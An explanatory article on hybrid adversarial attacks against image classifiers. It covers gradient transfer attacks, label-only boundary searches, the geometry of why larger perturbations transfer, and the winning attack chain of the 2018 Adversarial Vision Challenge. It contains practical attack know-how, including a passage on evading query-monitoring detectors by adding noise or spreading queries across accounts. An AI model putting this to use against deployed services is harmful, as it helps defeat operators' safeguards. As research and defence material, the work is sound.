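# Hybrid adversarial attacks: starting a boundary search from a gradient attack, and the trade-off between perturbation size and transfer

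## Two kinds of attack and three ways to combine them

A hybrid adversarial attack combines two older methods of fooling a machine-learning model. One computes gradients on a model the attacker has full access to. The other queries a model whose internals the attacker cannot see, and uses only the labels it returns. Nearly all the work concerns image classifiers. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and new variants were still appearing in 2025.

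*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of a bagel that look the same, but a classifier labels one of them a piano. The difference between the two images is the perturbation. An untargeted attack on the bagel succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack aimed at "piano" fails if the classifier answers "pretzel".

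How large a perturbation is depends on the ruler. To a classifier, an image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. One from ImageNet, with a thousand classes, usually has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. If δ is the list of changes, two measures of its size are in common use:

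- ℓ2 size: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- ℓ∞ size: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

Researchers usually write ℓ∞ sizes as fractions of 255, because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, uses sizes from 2/255, which it calls near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which is clearly visible. An ℓ2 size is harder to interpret because it grows with the number of pixels. Dividing it by √d, where d is the number of colour values in the image, and multiplying by 255 gives the typical change per colour value. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is a typical change of nearly 5 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 but less than 1 on ImageNet, so ℓ2 figures from the two collections can't be compared directly.

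The target model often runs behind a web service, where an attacker cannot compute its gradients. The attacker therefore creates an adversarial example on a second model, called the source model or surrogate. The example transfers if it also fools the target, which is more or less likely depending on how similar the two models are, according to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025). The attacker can also send the target an input and read its output, which counts as one query. Some services return confidence scores with the label, and score-based attacks use these scores. Label-only attacks, also called decision-based or hard-label attacks, use only the label.

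### Gradient attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to make an adversarial example on a model whose internals the attacker knows. Madry and colleagues wrote it in essentially this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

xₜ₊₁ = Π_ε [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) ]

In this formula, L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's prediction moves away from the correct label y. The attack changes the image to raise the loss, which training had lowered by adjusting the model. The gradient ∇ₓL measures, for each colour value in the current image xₜ, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves by the same step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π_ε then enforces the budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ measure,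 it sets any colour value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit.

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a colour value that starts at level 100 climbs to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if its gradient stays positive. A fifth step would bring it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. Other values may change direction along the way because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step. A single step of this kind is the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a targeted attack, the attacker instead uses a loss based on the chosen label.

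Running the same loop on a surrogate is still the standard transfer attack, and *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) describes it as such before trying to improve on it.

Nothing in the update rewards a small perturbation. Anything inside the budget is equally acceptable, so PGD tends to spend the lot. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, cite experiments in which PGD's solutions lay mostly at the corners of the permitted region, where every colour value has moved by the full ε. That follows from the problem PGD solves, which differs from the problem of finding the smallest perturbation. Writing f for the label the model assigns and x₀ for the original image, the two are:

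- Fixed budget: choose δ to maximise L(x₀ + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: choose δ to minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x₀ + δ) ≠ y.

In both cases the altered image must also stay within the valid range of colour values. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two kinds of attack as different ways of handling the same trade-off, since a more confident misclassification generally requires a larger perturbation. It also points out that researchers therefore score fixed-budget attacks by the share of images that succeed at a given ε and minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median size of the perturbation, and that neither score can be converted into the other. Hybrid attacks have features of both kinds, so their published results use both kinds of score.

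A fixed-budget attack pushes the image well into the region of wrong labels. A minimum-norm attack stops at the edge of that region, the decision boundary, where the model's label changes. Another model's boundary lies somewhere else, so such an example rarely fools the other model. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) tested six minimum-norm attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. All six succeeded every time on that classifier, but the same examples succeeded between 0% and 5.6% of the time on four other models. Those four models all had defences, which made this a harsh test of transfer.

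### Label-only attacks

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts from an image that the target model already gets wrong, however little it looks like the original, and moves towards the original. Gradient attacks go the other way, starting at the original image and moving away from it until the label changes. For an untargeted Boundary Attack, the starting image can be random coloured noise, which the attacker redraws until the model returns a wrong label. For a targeted attack, it is any image that the model places in the chosen class.

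Suppose the current image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original. The attack draws random noise, scales it to a small fraction of that distance and adds it to the image. It then projects the result back onto the sphere of radius 10 around the original, so the image moves sideways without getting closer. Next, it moves the image straight towards the original by, say, 1% of the distance, which reduces the distance to 9.9. The attacker sends this candidate to the target. If the label is still wrong (or, in a targeted attack, still the chosen one), the candidate becomes the current image. Otherwise, the attack discards the candidate and tries new noise from the old position.

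The current image is therefore always adversarial and its distance from the original never grows, so the attacker can stop whenever the result is good enough. The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways steps should stay adversarial. If far fewer do, the sideways step is too long and the attack shortens it. The attack shortens the inward step in a similar way, and it has converged once the inward step reaches zero.

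On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack did surprisingly well compared with two strong gradient methods. Its perturbations were smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack's and somewhat larger than DeepFool's. But it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues stressed that the Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries to find a perturbation people cannot see than to find the smallest one it can reach.

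Later methods need fewer queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the probes that the Boundary Attack would discard. It sends a batch of random probes around a point on the boundary and combines the model's outputs to estimate the direction that leads deeper into the wrong region. The attack steps in that direction, then runs a binary search back towards the original to find the boundary again.

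Ray search looks for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the original image, rather than walking along the boundary. Chen and Gu's version, RayS, tries only directions that shift each colour value up or down by the same amount, and it doesn't estimate gradients.

### What each kind lacks

The attacker gets no feedback from the target while making a transferred example. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the success rate of such attacks "inconsistent" in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. Chen and colleagues note that a good surrogate often requires careful design or even some of the target's training data.

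When the attack succeeds, the perturbation is usually larger than necessary for that image. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or 0.031. HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ∞ size of 0.007, less than a quarter of that budget, using 20,000 queries per image against an ImageNet classifier.

Label-only search, by contrast, gets close to the smallest perturbation for the actual target, but it needs a starting point and a great many queries. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance that Chen and colleagues measured on ResNet classifiers after different numbers of queries.

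| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
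| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Targeted attacks on ImageNet still produce especially large perturbations. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median image differs from the original by about 25 levels out of 255 at a typical colour value, which anyone would notice. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave targeted attacks the same number of queries on ImageNet and allowed an ℓ∞ size of 0.2, about 51/255, which is well past clearly visible. HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5% of the images, and the paper's new method on 40.2%. RayS succeeded on none, but it was designed for untargeted attacks and, unlike HopSkipJump, had no image of the target class to start from.

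Queries take time, services charge for each one, and sending many makes an attack easier to detect. Chen and colleagues give the example of Google's image-recognition service, which accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, attacking one image takes 11 minutes with 20,000 queries and 11 hours with the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million.

The need to avoid detection may be the tightest limit on a boundary search, because each candidate is nearly a copy of the last. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes defences that record incoming queries and flag runs of similar ones, after which the operator can ban the account. Label-only attacks are obvious targets for these defences, since they often need up to tens of thousands of such queries. Attackers can respond by adding random noise or spreading the queries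 over several accounts, and innocent queries can also be similar, such as successive frames from a security camera. Still, an attack that needs ten queries gives a detector far fewer similar queries to find than one that needs ten thousand.

### Three designs

The two kinds of attack have different weaknesses, so researchers keep trying to combine them. The combinations differ mainly in how they use the surrogate model.

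In the simplest design, the attacker runs a gradient attack (PGD) on the source model, checks with one query that the result fools the target, and starts a label-only search from it instead of from random noise. The search then shrinks the perturbation while keeping the label wrong.

The figures in the table suggest how many queries a transferred start can save. A PGD example with a budget of 8/255 lies at most 12.2 from an ImageNet original in ℓ2 distance (8/255 × √150,528). Starting from noise, the untargeted Boundary Attack is still at 31.95 after 5,000 queries, so a transferred start would save more than 5,000 queries. Untargeted HopSkipJump gets below 12.2 within its first 1,000 queries, so it has far less to gain. In the targeted case, even HopSkipJump needs between 5,000 and 20,000 queries to get that close, so a transferred start would help most there. However, transfer is also least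 dependable in that case. Li and colleagues report that the early substitute-model attack did not work well for targeted examples. These estimates are rough, because two images at the same distance from the original can be in very different places along the boundary.

The starting point may also affect where the search ends up, but the early papers differ on this. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image and found that it reached basically two solutions, at similar distances from the original. If that is typical, a better start saves queries and changes little else. Chen and colleagues suspected that a targeted search from an arbitrary image of the target class can get stuck in a bad local minimum, and they left better starting points to future work.

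A more ambitious design uses the surrogate at every step. The search starts and proceeds like a label-only attack, but the surrogate's gradient influences the choice of the next probe. Chen and colleagues describe an early example, the Biased Boundary Attack, which draws its candidates by mixing a surrogate's gradient with smooth random noise. This can considerably reduce the number of queries, and it doesn't require a finished PGD example to transfer, though the surrogate's gradient must still be of some use near the target's boundary. Ma and colleagues regard the weighting of the surrogate as the unsolved part of the earlier methods, which fixed it by trial and had no way to correct it when the gradient was misleading.

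HORNET, the remaining design, uses the target's answers only to set the perturbation budget ε. The attacker runs PGD on the source model with a small ε and sends the result to the target. If it fails, the attacker doubles ε and runs PGD again from scratch; once an example succeeds, a binary search narrows ε down. Each query requires a complete PGD run, which is easy for an attacker who owns the source model, and Wu and colleagues allowed only 20 queries for the binary search. Because the pattern of the perturbation depends only on the source model, the method can find the smallest budget at which that model's examples fool the target, but it cannot reduce the perturbation further by following the target's own boundary, as a boundary search can.

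Each of these designs needs both a surrogate and access to the target, so it ought to outperform simpler attacks that need only one of them. Published comparisons have not always tested this. *TransferBench*, a NeurIPS 2025 benchmark, examined attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries to the target. It described earlier evaluations as overly optimistic, partly because they had never established "whether querying the target to refine the attack is really required".

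## Why larger perturbations fool more models

Two models trained for the same task tend to have decision boundaries in similar places. An adversarial example that stops at the source model's boundary may therefore need only a slightly larger perturbation to cross the target model's. How much larger depends on the gap between the two boundaries, which a researcher with access to both models can measure.

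### Measuring the gap

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, were the first to do so. Most of their figures come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 grey pixels. They chose a direction for each digit and moved the image along it in steps of 0.05 until the model's label changed. They then did the same with a second model in the same direction. If d is a direction of length 1, the two quantities are:

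- Distance from image x to the boundary of model f: the smallest r > 0 for which f(x + r·d) ≠ f(x).
- Gap between models f₁ and f₂: the absolute difference between their two distances.

They used three directions: towards the nearest test digit of another class, towards a random input that the model puts in another class, and along an adversarial perturbation made by one gradient step on the first model. The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models and directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary, even when one model was a neural network and the other a simple logistic regression.

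For two neural networks, the average distance to the source's boundary along the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation of 1.96, about 20% larger than the source requires, is therefore enough on average to cross both boundaries. The attack used a perturbation of size 5, which changes a typical pixel by about 46 grey levels out of 255, compared with about 18 for a perturbation of 1.96. A perturbation of size 5 is well past both boundaries, so the attack's examples should transfer. On similar networks, 95% of the examples that fooled the source transferred.

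Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurement with a target trained on adversarial examples. The gap roughly doubled to 0.63, but the total of 2.27 was still less than half the size of the perturbation the attack used. They concluded that this early form of adversarial training had barely moved the boundary and mainly damaged the gradients that a direct attack relies on.

These figures are averages over many digits, so a perturbation of exactly 1.96 would fall short on every digit whose boundary lies further out. In one exception, where the source was a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger. The paper attributes this to the way that model handled ten classes.

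A larger perturbation budget ε also gives the attacker more directions to choose from. Suppose the boundary is flat and the shortest perturbation that crosses it has length r. A perturbation of length ε in another direction also crosses if its component along the shortest direction is at least r. If k perpendicular perturbations of length ε have equal components along the shortest direction, each component can be as large as ε/√k. All k can therefore cross if k ≤ (ε/r)², so doubling the budget quadruples this limit on the number of perpendicular directions.

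With a budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions on one fully connected network, 25 of which also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the successful directions, scaled to the same size, fooled the source network 99% of the time and the target network 89%. Convolutional networks, which are more often used for images, shared far fewer directions, with about 15 working on the source and only 2 on the target.

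### An example in two dimensions

Real images have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show what happens to an adversarial example as it grows and shrinks. Place the original image at (0, 0) and let three models have straight boundaries:

- The source errs when x₁ ≥ 1.
- The target errs when 0.866·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ ≥ 1.2.
- A third model, which the attacker never queries, errs when 0.866·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ ≥ 1.3.

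Each model's score is the left-hand side of its rule. The target's boundary is tilted 30 degrees from the source's in one direction, and the third model's is tilted 30 degrees in the other.

| Attack | Ends at | ℓ2 size | Source score (errs at 1) | Target score (errs at 1.2) | Third model's score (errs at 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm attack on the source | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
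| PGD on the source, budget 2 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| PGD result shrunk along its own line | (1.39, 0) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Full walk along the target's boundary | (1.04, 0.6) | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The minimum-norm attack takes the shortest path across the source model's boundary and fools only that model. PGD starts in the same direction, because the source model's gradient points along x₁, but it uses its full perturbation budget and fools all three models.

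The attacker then shrinks the perturbation by moving the example straight back towards the original. The example keeps fooling the target until the perturbation falls to 1.2/0.866 = 1.39. By that point the third model already gives the correct label, because it stops being fooled at 1.3/0.866 = 1.50. A boundary search would then slide along the target's boundary to the point nearest the original, (1.04, 0.6).

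This last move reduces the size only from 1.39 to 1.20, but it halves the third model's score. Most of that drop comes from the change of direction. A perturbation of size 1.20 along PGD's original line would have given the third model a score of 1.04. Instead, the walk turned towards the target's weak direction, which is 60 degrees from the third model's, so the score fell to 0.60.

The source is still barely fooled at the end, but the search doesn't guarantee this. If the target's threshold had been 1.1 instead of 1.2, the walk would have ended at (0.95, 0.55), where the source classifies the input correctly again. Whether the third model stays fooled also depends on its tilt. One with the same tilt as the target and a threshold of 1.15 would have stayed fooled throughout.

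Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general version of this arithmetic. If the target's loss is close to linear near the image, an ℓ2 attack made on the source raises it by approximately

Δℓ = ε · cos θ · ‖∇ℓ‖

where ε is the budget, θ is the angle between the source's gradient and the target's, and ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient, or how sensitive the target is to small changes. In the two-dimensional example, cos θ is 0.866 and the target's gradient has length 1, so a budget of 2 raises its score by 1.73. Poor alignment can be offset by a larger perturbation, up to a point: a source at 60 degrees to the target needs twice the budget of a perfectly aligned one, and a source at 90 degrees gets nowhere at any budget. The formula also becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows, because real boundaries curve.

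To test this, they trained several kinds of classifier to tell 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 digits for the source and target models. Attacks made on better-aligned sources came closer to doing as much damage as a direct attack on the target. Simple, strongly regularised models made better sources on average than complex ones, and fooling them took larger perturbations. Complex models make worse sources because their loss has many small bumps near the original image, and an attack can stop on one that no other model shares. Robust models, which the work on Hybrid Batch Attacks later tried as surrogates, also require larger perturbations.

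### Confidence as a dial

An attacker usually can't see the gap between boundaries, but can choose how confidently the source should be wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built this choice into their attack as a parameter called κ (kappa). Their attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty:

penalty = max( (highest score among the other classes) − (score of the chosen class), −κ )

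The scores are the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the chosen class ties for the highest score, so moving past the boundary doesn't reduce it further. With κ = 20, the penalty keeps falling until the chosen class leads by 20, so the attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces that lead.

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on different halves of the training data and raised the attack's confidence parameter, κ, from 0 to 40. The share of examples that transferred rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. They then replaced the second model with one protected by defensive distillation, a defence of the time that trained a network on another network's softened probabilities. Transfer again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. The attack needed more confidence to transfer to this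 less similar model, much as Tramèr and colleagues later found a larger gap for a defended model.

Raising κ improves transfer only up to a point. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar experiment with 9,000 MNIST examples for each value of κ, again aimed at a distilled network. Success peaked at κ = 50 and then declined, except for the target classes that were easiest to reach. Above that value, the attack often had no example to transfer because it could not produce one with the required lead even on the undefended source model.

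Demontis and colleagues treated it as settled by earlier work that confident adversarial examples transfer better, so they used only attacks that maximise confidence within a limit on perturbation size and did not run a new comparison with minimum-norm attacks. The direct evidence on the confidence parameter κ comes from MNIST, where models agree unusually well. On larger images, a confident error on the source model is a much less reliable sign that the example will fool other models.

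### Why direction matters as well

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The untargeted gradient attacks below all used ResNet-50 as the source model, 1,000 ImageNet-style images, ten steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The figures are the percentage of images that each model misclassified.

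| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Average over 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 38.3 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

I-FGSM is the PGD loop started from the original image. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients. MEF uses gradients from points around the current image, and OPS uses gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies. The columns for VGG-16 and the vision transformer measure only transfer, while the average also includes the source model and five defended systems. All four attacks fooled the source model almost every time with the same perturbation budget, but their success on the vision transformer ranged from 7.5% to 90.6%.

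In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain such differences by the shape of the source model's loss. A plain gradient attack climbs quickly to a high but narrow peak. The peak is in a slightly different place on another model, so the same image may miss it. An image in the middle of a broad, flat region of high loss can still have a high loss after that shift. Sampling around the current image helps an attack find flat regions, but purely random sampling tends to reach a lower loss. Their method was designed to find regions that are both flat and high in loss.

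The Intermediate Level Attack had tested the effect of direction earlier, by modifying examples that already existed. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from an adversarial example x′ made by another method and use it as a guide. A network processes an image in layers, and F(x) stands for the output of one chosen layer in the middle. The attack looks for a new image x″ that maximises

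[F(x″) − F(x)] · [F(x′) − F(x)]

within the same ℓ∞ budget. The dot product grows when the new example disturbs the middle layer in the same direction as the guide, only more strongly. The pixels can't change by more than before, but the disturbance inside the network can.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of I-FGSM with 10 steps of I-FGSM followed by 10 steps of their own attack. Both versions used ResNet18 as the source model, with perturbations limited to 0.015, just under 4/255. The combined attack was much better at fooling other networks. SENet18 classified 27.5% of the altered images correctly, compared with 44.4% after I-FGSM alone, and GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 35.8%. The combined attack was slightly worse at fooling ResNet18 itself, whose accuracy rose from 3.3% to 7.6%.

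Transfer also depended on the quality of the guide. When Huang and colleagues replaced the I-FGSM guide with a perturbation that fooled several models at once, transfer improved substantially for the early layers but little for the later ones. In the later layers, the I-FGSM perturbation already pointed in nearly the same direction as its replacement.

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argued that the two-stage design has a weakness, because the final perturbation inevitably drifts away from its guide inside the network. They proposed finding a good direction and a large disturbance in a single stage. In the 2026 benchmark, the original two-stage attack beat MI-FGSM on VGG-16, fooling it on 68.7% of images, but did not beat MI-FGSM on the vision transformer, which it fooled on only 12.8%.

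A larger perturbation doesn't transfer if the source's direction never leads to the target's boundary. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case from MNIST images of 3s and 7s. They altered two central pixels so that the pixel values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use that pattern, but a quadratic model can rely on it completely. Small perturbations fooled each model, but those that fooled one didn't fool the other. On the unaltered digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the same two types of model.

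### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

Two perturbations with the same ℓ∞ budget can differ in visibility and in size by other measures. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, show an image attacked at 16/255 by PGD, MEF and OPS. The PGD version looks clean, while the other two have visible speckle and fringes, which the researchers attribute to colour values that moved by the full ε. Some of the stronger attacks' advantage may therefore come from perturbations that are larger in ℓ2 norm but still within the same ℓ∞ limit.

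Dai and colleagues argue that the apparent trade-off between image quality and transfer comes from comparing attacks at one fixed budget. When they varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost every measure of image quality. A weak attack needs a larger budget to reach the same success rate, which makes its images look worse. For any one method, a larger perturbation still increases transfer, but a better method transfers more at the same perturbation size.

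They also modified existing attacks to penalize the largest change in the perturbation, using only the source model. At 16/255, this improved two standard image-quality scores by an average of 17% and 14%, while attack success stayed the same or rose. Some of the visible change was therefore evidently not needed for transfer.

However, image-quality scores are an imperfect guide to what people notice. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared 24 such scores with more than 30,000 human annotations of images from 20 attacks. Some scores were useful, but a significant gap remained between the scores and what people could see.

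### What polishing does to other models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that would settle how polishing affects transfer. Such an experiment would make an example on a source model, test it on several models that the attacker never queries, polish it against the target, and test it on the same models again. It would also need a control that scales the original PGD perturbation down to the polished size, because otherwise a loss of transfer could come from the smaller size or from the new direction.

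The nearest published result starts with small perturbations and enlarges them. Huang and colleagues also used their attack on examples from DeepFool, a minimum-norm method. DeepFool's examples, made on ResNet18, left SENet18 with an accuracy of 87.4%. Using them as guides for perturbations within a budget of 0.015 lowered that to 43.7%. So an example that barely transfers can still contain a useful direction, and transfer improves greatly when an attack pushes further in that direction. But their attack changes the direction as well as the size, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

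The simplest kind of polishing shrinks the perturbation along its own line, and the geometry allows a rough prediction of how this affects transfer. Suppose that the target and a third model were trained in the same way, and that a set of PGD examples fools both. Either model is equally likely to have the nearer boundary on each line, so about half of the examples should stop fooling the third model when they are shrunk until they only just fool the target.

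A boundary walk should lose more transfer because, if it ran to completion, it would find the smallest perturbation that fools the target. A minimum-norm attack with full access to the target would produce the same result, and such examples rarely transferred in HORNET's tests, though the other models in those tests were all defended. In practice, a walk stops when it runs out of queries, so it may keep part of the original PGD direction and some of its transfer.

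The loss of transfer matters if the operator retrains the model, since the new version is in effect a third model, or if the attacker wants to use one image against several services. It doesn't matter to an attacker who has one fixed target and needs the example only once. The two-dimensional example suggests a compromise. The attacker could stop shrinking the perturbation early, since any size from 1.50 upwards along PGD's line still fools all three models. But the attacker can't find this threshold by querying the target, because the target's labels don't depend on where the third model's boundary lies.

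## The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge: a transferred attack finished by a boundary walk

In 2018 a transferred gradient attack followed by a boundary search won the untargeted track of the Adversarial Vision Challenge. This public contest ran from July to November as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference then called NIPS. Its organisers included all three inventors of the Boundary Attack. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) write in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that they wanted attacks that use only a model's final decision and need few queries. Attackers in the previous year's contest could not query the defences, so they all had to rely on transfer.

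### Rules and scoring

The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The organisers thought full ImageNet would require too much computing power from entrants, and that even people often struggled to recognise CIFAR-10 images. They collected the test images themselves and kept them secret.

Entrants could submit a defended model, an untargeted attack or a targeted attack. An attack could query a model up to 1,000 times per original image, and the model returned only a label each time. Models had to give the same answer to the same input and could not store earlier inputs, so attackers did not have to deal with noisy answers or defences that detect runs of similar queries.

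The score for an attack was

median of ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ over all test images and the five best defences,

where x₀ is the original image and x′ is the image the attack returned. Lower was better. The contest's software notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces under the title *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, specify that colour values run from 0 to 1. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 of them, so an ℓ2 distance of 1 is a typical change of 2.3 levels out of 255.

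If an attack found no adversarial image, the organisers recorded the distance from the original to a plain grey image, which is very large. The score was a median, so the exact size of that distance made no difference. If an attack failed on 30% of the image–model pairs, its score was the distance that about 71% of its successes (50 out of 70) stayed under. An attack could therefore miss many images and still place well, but one that failed on more than half had no useful score.

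The untargeted attack track drew 96 participants, the targeted attack track 63, and the defence track 352. Running 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images would have taken two billion queries and up to 925 days of GPU time. The organisers instead held elimination rounds on small sets of images, dropping the worse half each time, and scored the finalists on 500 images that no earlier round had used.

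### The winning chain

Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, of ÉTS Montréal, entered as JeromeR. Their attack has five steps:

1. On each of eleven surrogates, make two perturbations of the original image, one with a single gradient step and one with DDN, an iterative attack of their own.
2. Divide each perturbation by its ℓ2 length. This leaves 22 directions, all of length 1.
3. Along each direction, use the target's labels to find the shortest distance at which the label changes.
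4. Keep the image with the smallest perturbation.
5. Start a Boundary Attack from that image.

In the third step, the attack tries a small distance and increases it exponentially until the target misclassifies the image, then narrows the distance with a binary search. Suppose the target's boundary lies 1.7 from the original along one direction. Distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 leave the label correct, and 2 changes it. The binary search then tries 1.5 (correct), 1.75 (wrong), 1.625 (correct) and 1.6875 (correct), and settles on 1.75. At eight queries per direction, 22 directions would use 176 of the 1,000 queries and leave more than 800 for the Boundary Attack. The actual split depended on settings such as the first distance and the precision of the search.

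The chain keeps only the direction of the gradient attack. It discards the attack's length, which reflects where the surrogate's boundary lies, and measures a new length on the target. The surrogate's example therefore doesn't need to fool the target as it stands. DDN is a minimum-norm attack, so its examples would rarely fool another model, but the line search continues in that direction until it reaches the target's boundary.

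The angle of the direction still matters, as in the formula of Demontis and colleagues. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a direction 80 degrees off the shortest path is almost six times the shortest distance. Trying 22 directions and keeping the one with the shortest distance amounts to picking the best angle for each image. A poor surrogate wastes some queries but can't make the result worse if there are queries to spare. A random direction would be nearly useless, because in 12,288 dimensions the cosine of its angle to the shortest path is typically about 1/111, which makes the distance to a flat boundary over a hundred times the shortest distance.

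The Boundary Attack at the end can then do what the line search can't, which is to change the direction.

### How DDN works

DDN stands for Decoupled Direction and Norm. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, designed it to find small perturbations in few steps. It keeps a perturbation δ and a separate length ε, which starts at 1. Each step makes three updates, where g is the surrogate's gradient at the current image:

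- δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖
- ε ← 0.95ε if the current image already fools the surrogate, and 1.05ε if it does not
- new image = x₀ + ε · δ/‖δ‖

The first line turns the perturbation towards a higher loss. The second reduces its length ε by 5% after a success and increases it by 5% after a failure. The third puts the image at exactly distance ε from the original, after which the attack clips any colour value outside the valid range. The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. Near the boundary the image alternates between the two sides, and each pair of crossings multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the length still slowly decreases. At the end DDN returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the surrogate.

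The Carlini–Wagner attack solves the same problem with a weighted penalty and has to find a suitable weight for every image. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. DDN doesn't need this weight because it checks the label to decide whether to shrink or grow the perturbation.

DDN's main advantage is speed. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN with 100 steps took under ten minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time, with a mean ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.38. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on every image, but its mean was 0.47 and it took more than 35 hours. DeepFool also averaged 0.38 but failed slightly more often than DDN. On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN (1.40 against 1.46), but it needed about 54,000 gradient computations per batch instead of 100.

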